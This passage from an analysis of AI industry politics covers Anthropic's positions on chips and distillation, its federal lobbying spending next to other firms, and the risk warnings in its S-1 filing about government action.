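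Anthropic's positions on chips and distillation probably help it commercially more than any of its others, because the policies it supports would mainly burden its Chinese competitors and put almost no burden on Anthropic. These positions also follow from the security concerns it has expressed for years. Huang's position is just as convenient for Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model and would lose sales under the export limits Amodei favors.

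Much of the public argument on behalf of small developers comes from large companies and wealthy investors. Small developers also have their own complaints. The September coalition letter pointed out one of them, that the White House mostly left them out when it previewed its framework. The size thresholds in state laws address their worry about cost, but do less for open-weight developers, whose main fear is a rule that requires them to be able to withdraw a model. An exemption for small companies would not help an open-weight developer that grew past the threshold.

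### Lobbying

Anthropic spent over $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the first quarter of 2024, the company spent only $180,000. OpenAI's lobbying spending reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic still spent more.

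| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent about one dollar on lobbying for every $5,800 of its revenue that quarter. Lobbying is cheap compared with what a favorable rule could be worth, so a small budget doesn't show that a company wants little from the government.

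The figures also don't show what a company was asking for. Anthropic reported lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Some of that work took place after June 12, when the company was trying to get its models back. The disclosures don't separate money spent to escape the June 2026 order from money spent to promote mandatory testing.

The disclosures leave out campaign spending, which is larger. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm have helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules and started with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman's contribution was personal, so it may not reflect OpenAI's interests.

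### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, Anthropic published its *S-1*, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Reuters had seen the prospectus weeks earlier. In it, Anthropic described the Pentagon dispute and the June 2026 order, and warned that the government could take similar action again. It wrote that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, employees and investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning of "material revenue losses" referred to the Pentagon dispute, not the June 2026 order.

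Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic also told investors it might face enforcement that rivals in a similar position would not. Officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions. The company listed the White House's review framework and the possible return of export controls among its risks. It still expected to continue its political advocacy.

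#### Why the filing lists so much

The law gives every company a reason to write warnings like these, so they don't necessarily show that the regime hurt Anthropic. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement leaves out an important fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

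If leaving out one warning raised the chance of losing a lawsuit by one in ten thousand, and the suit would cost 1 percent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised, the omission would cost about $81,000 on average. That is far more than the cost of writing a paragraph. A company in that position will mention almost anything that could go wrong, so its warnings tell readers what risks it faces but not how likely they are.

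The length of the list isn't much of a guide either. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400. Mowshowitz found most of Anthropic's filing to be repetitive boilerplate, and thought the company played down the dangers of AI to sound more like a normal business.

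Statements about the past deserve more weight than warnings about the future, because a false one could lead to a lawsuit. One such statement bears directly on trigger firms. Anthropic wrote that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" as grounds for closer scrutiny, or for stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. This supports the idea that reporting a danger first can hurt a developer. It is also a flattering way to describe a dispute with the government, and Anthropic doesn't identify the regulators or their requirements in that sentence.

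In another passage, which Lansing quotes, Anthropic warned that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". That is the opposite of what Sacks alleges, but it is also only a statement about what could happen. A risk section is meant for bad news, so it would not have included any benefit to Anthropic from OpenAI's 13-day wait for GPT-5.6.
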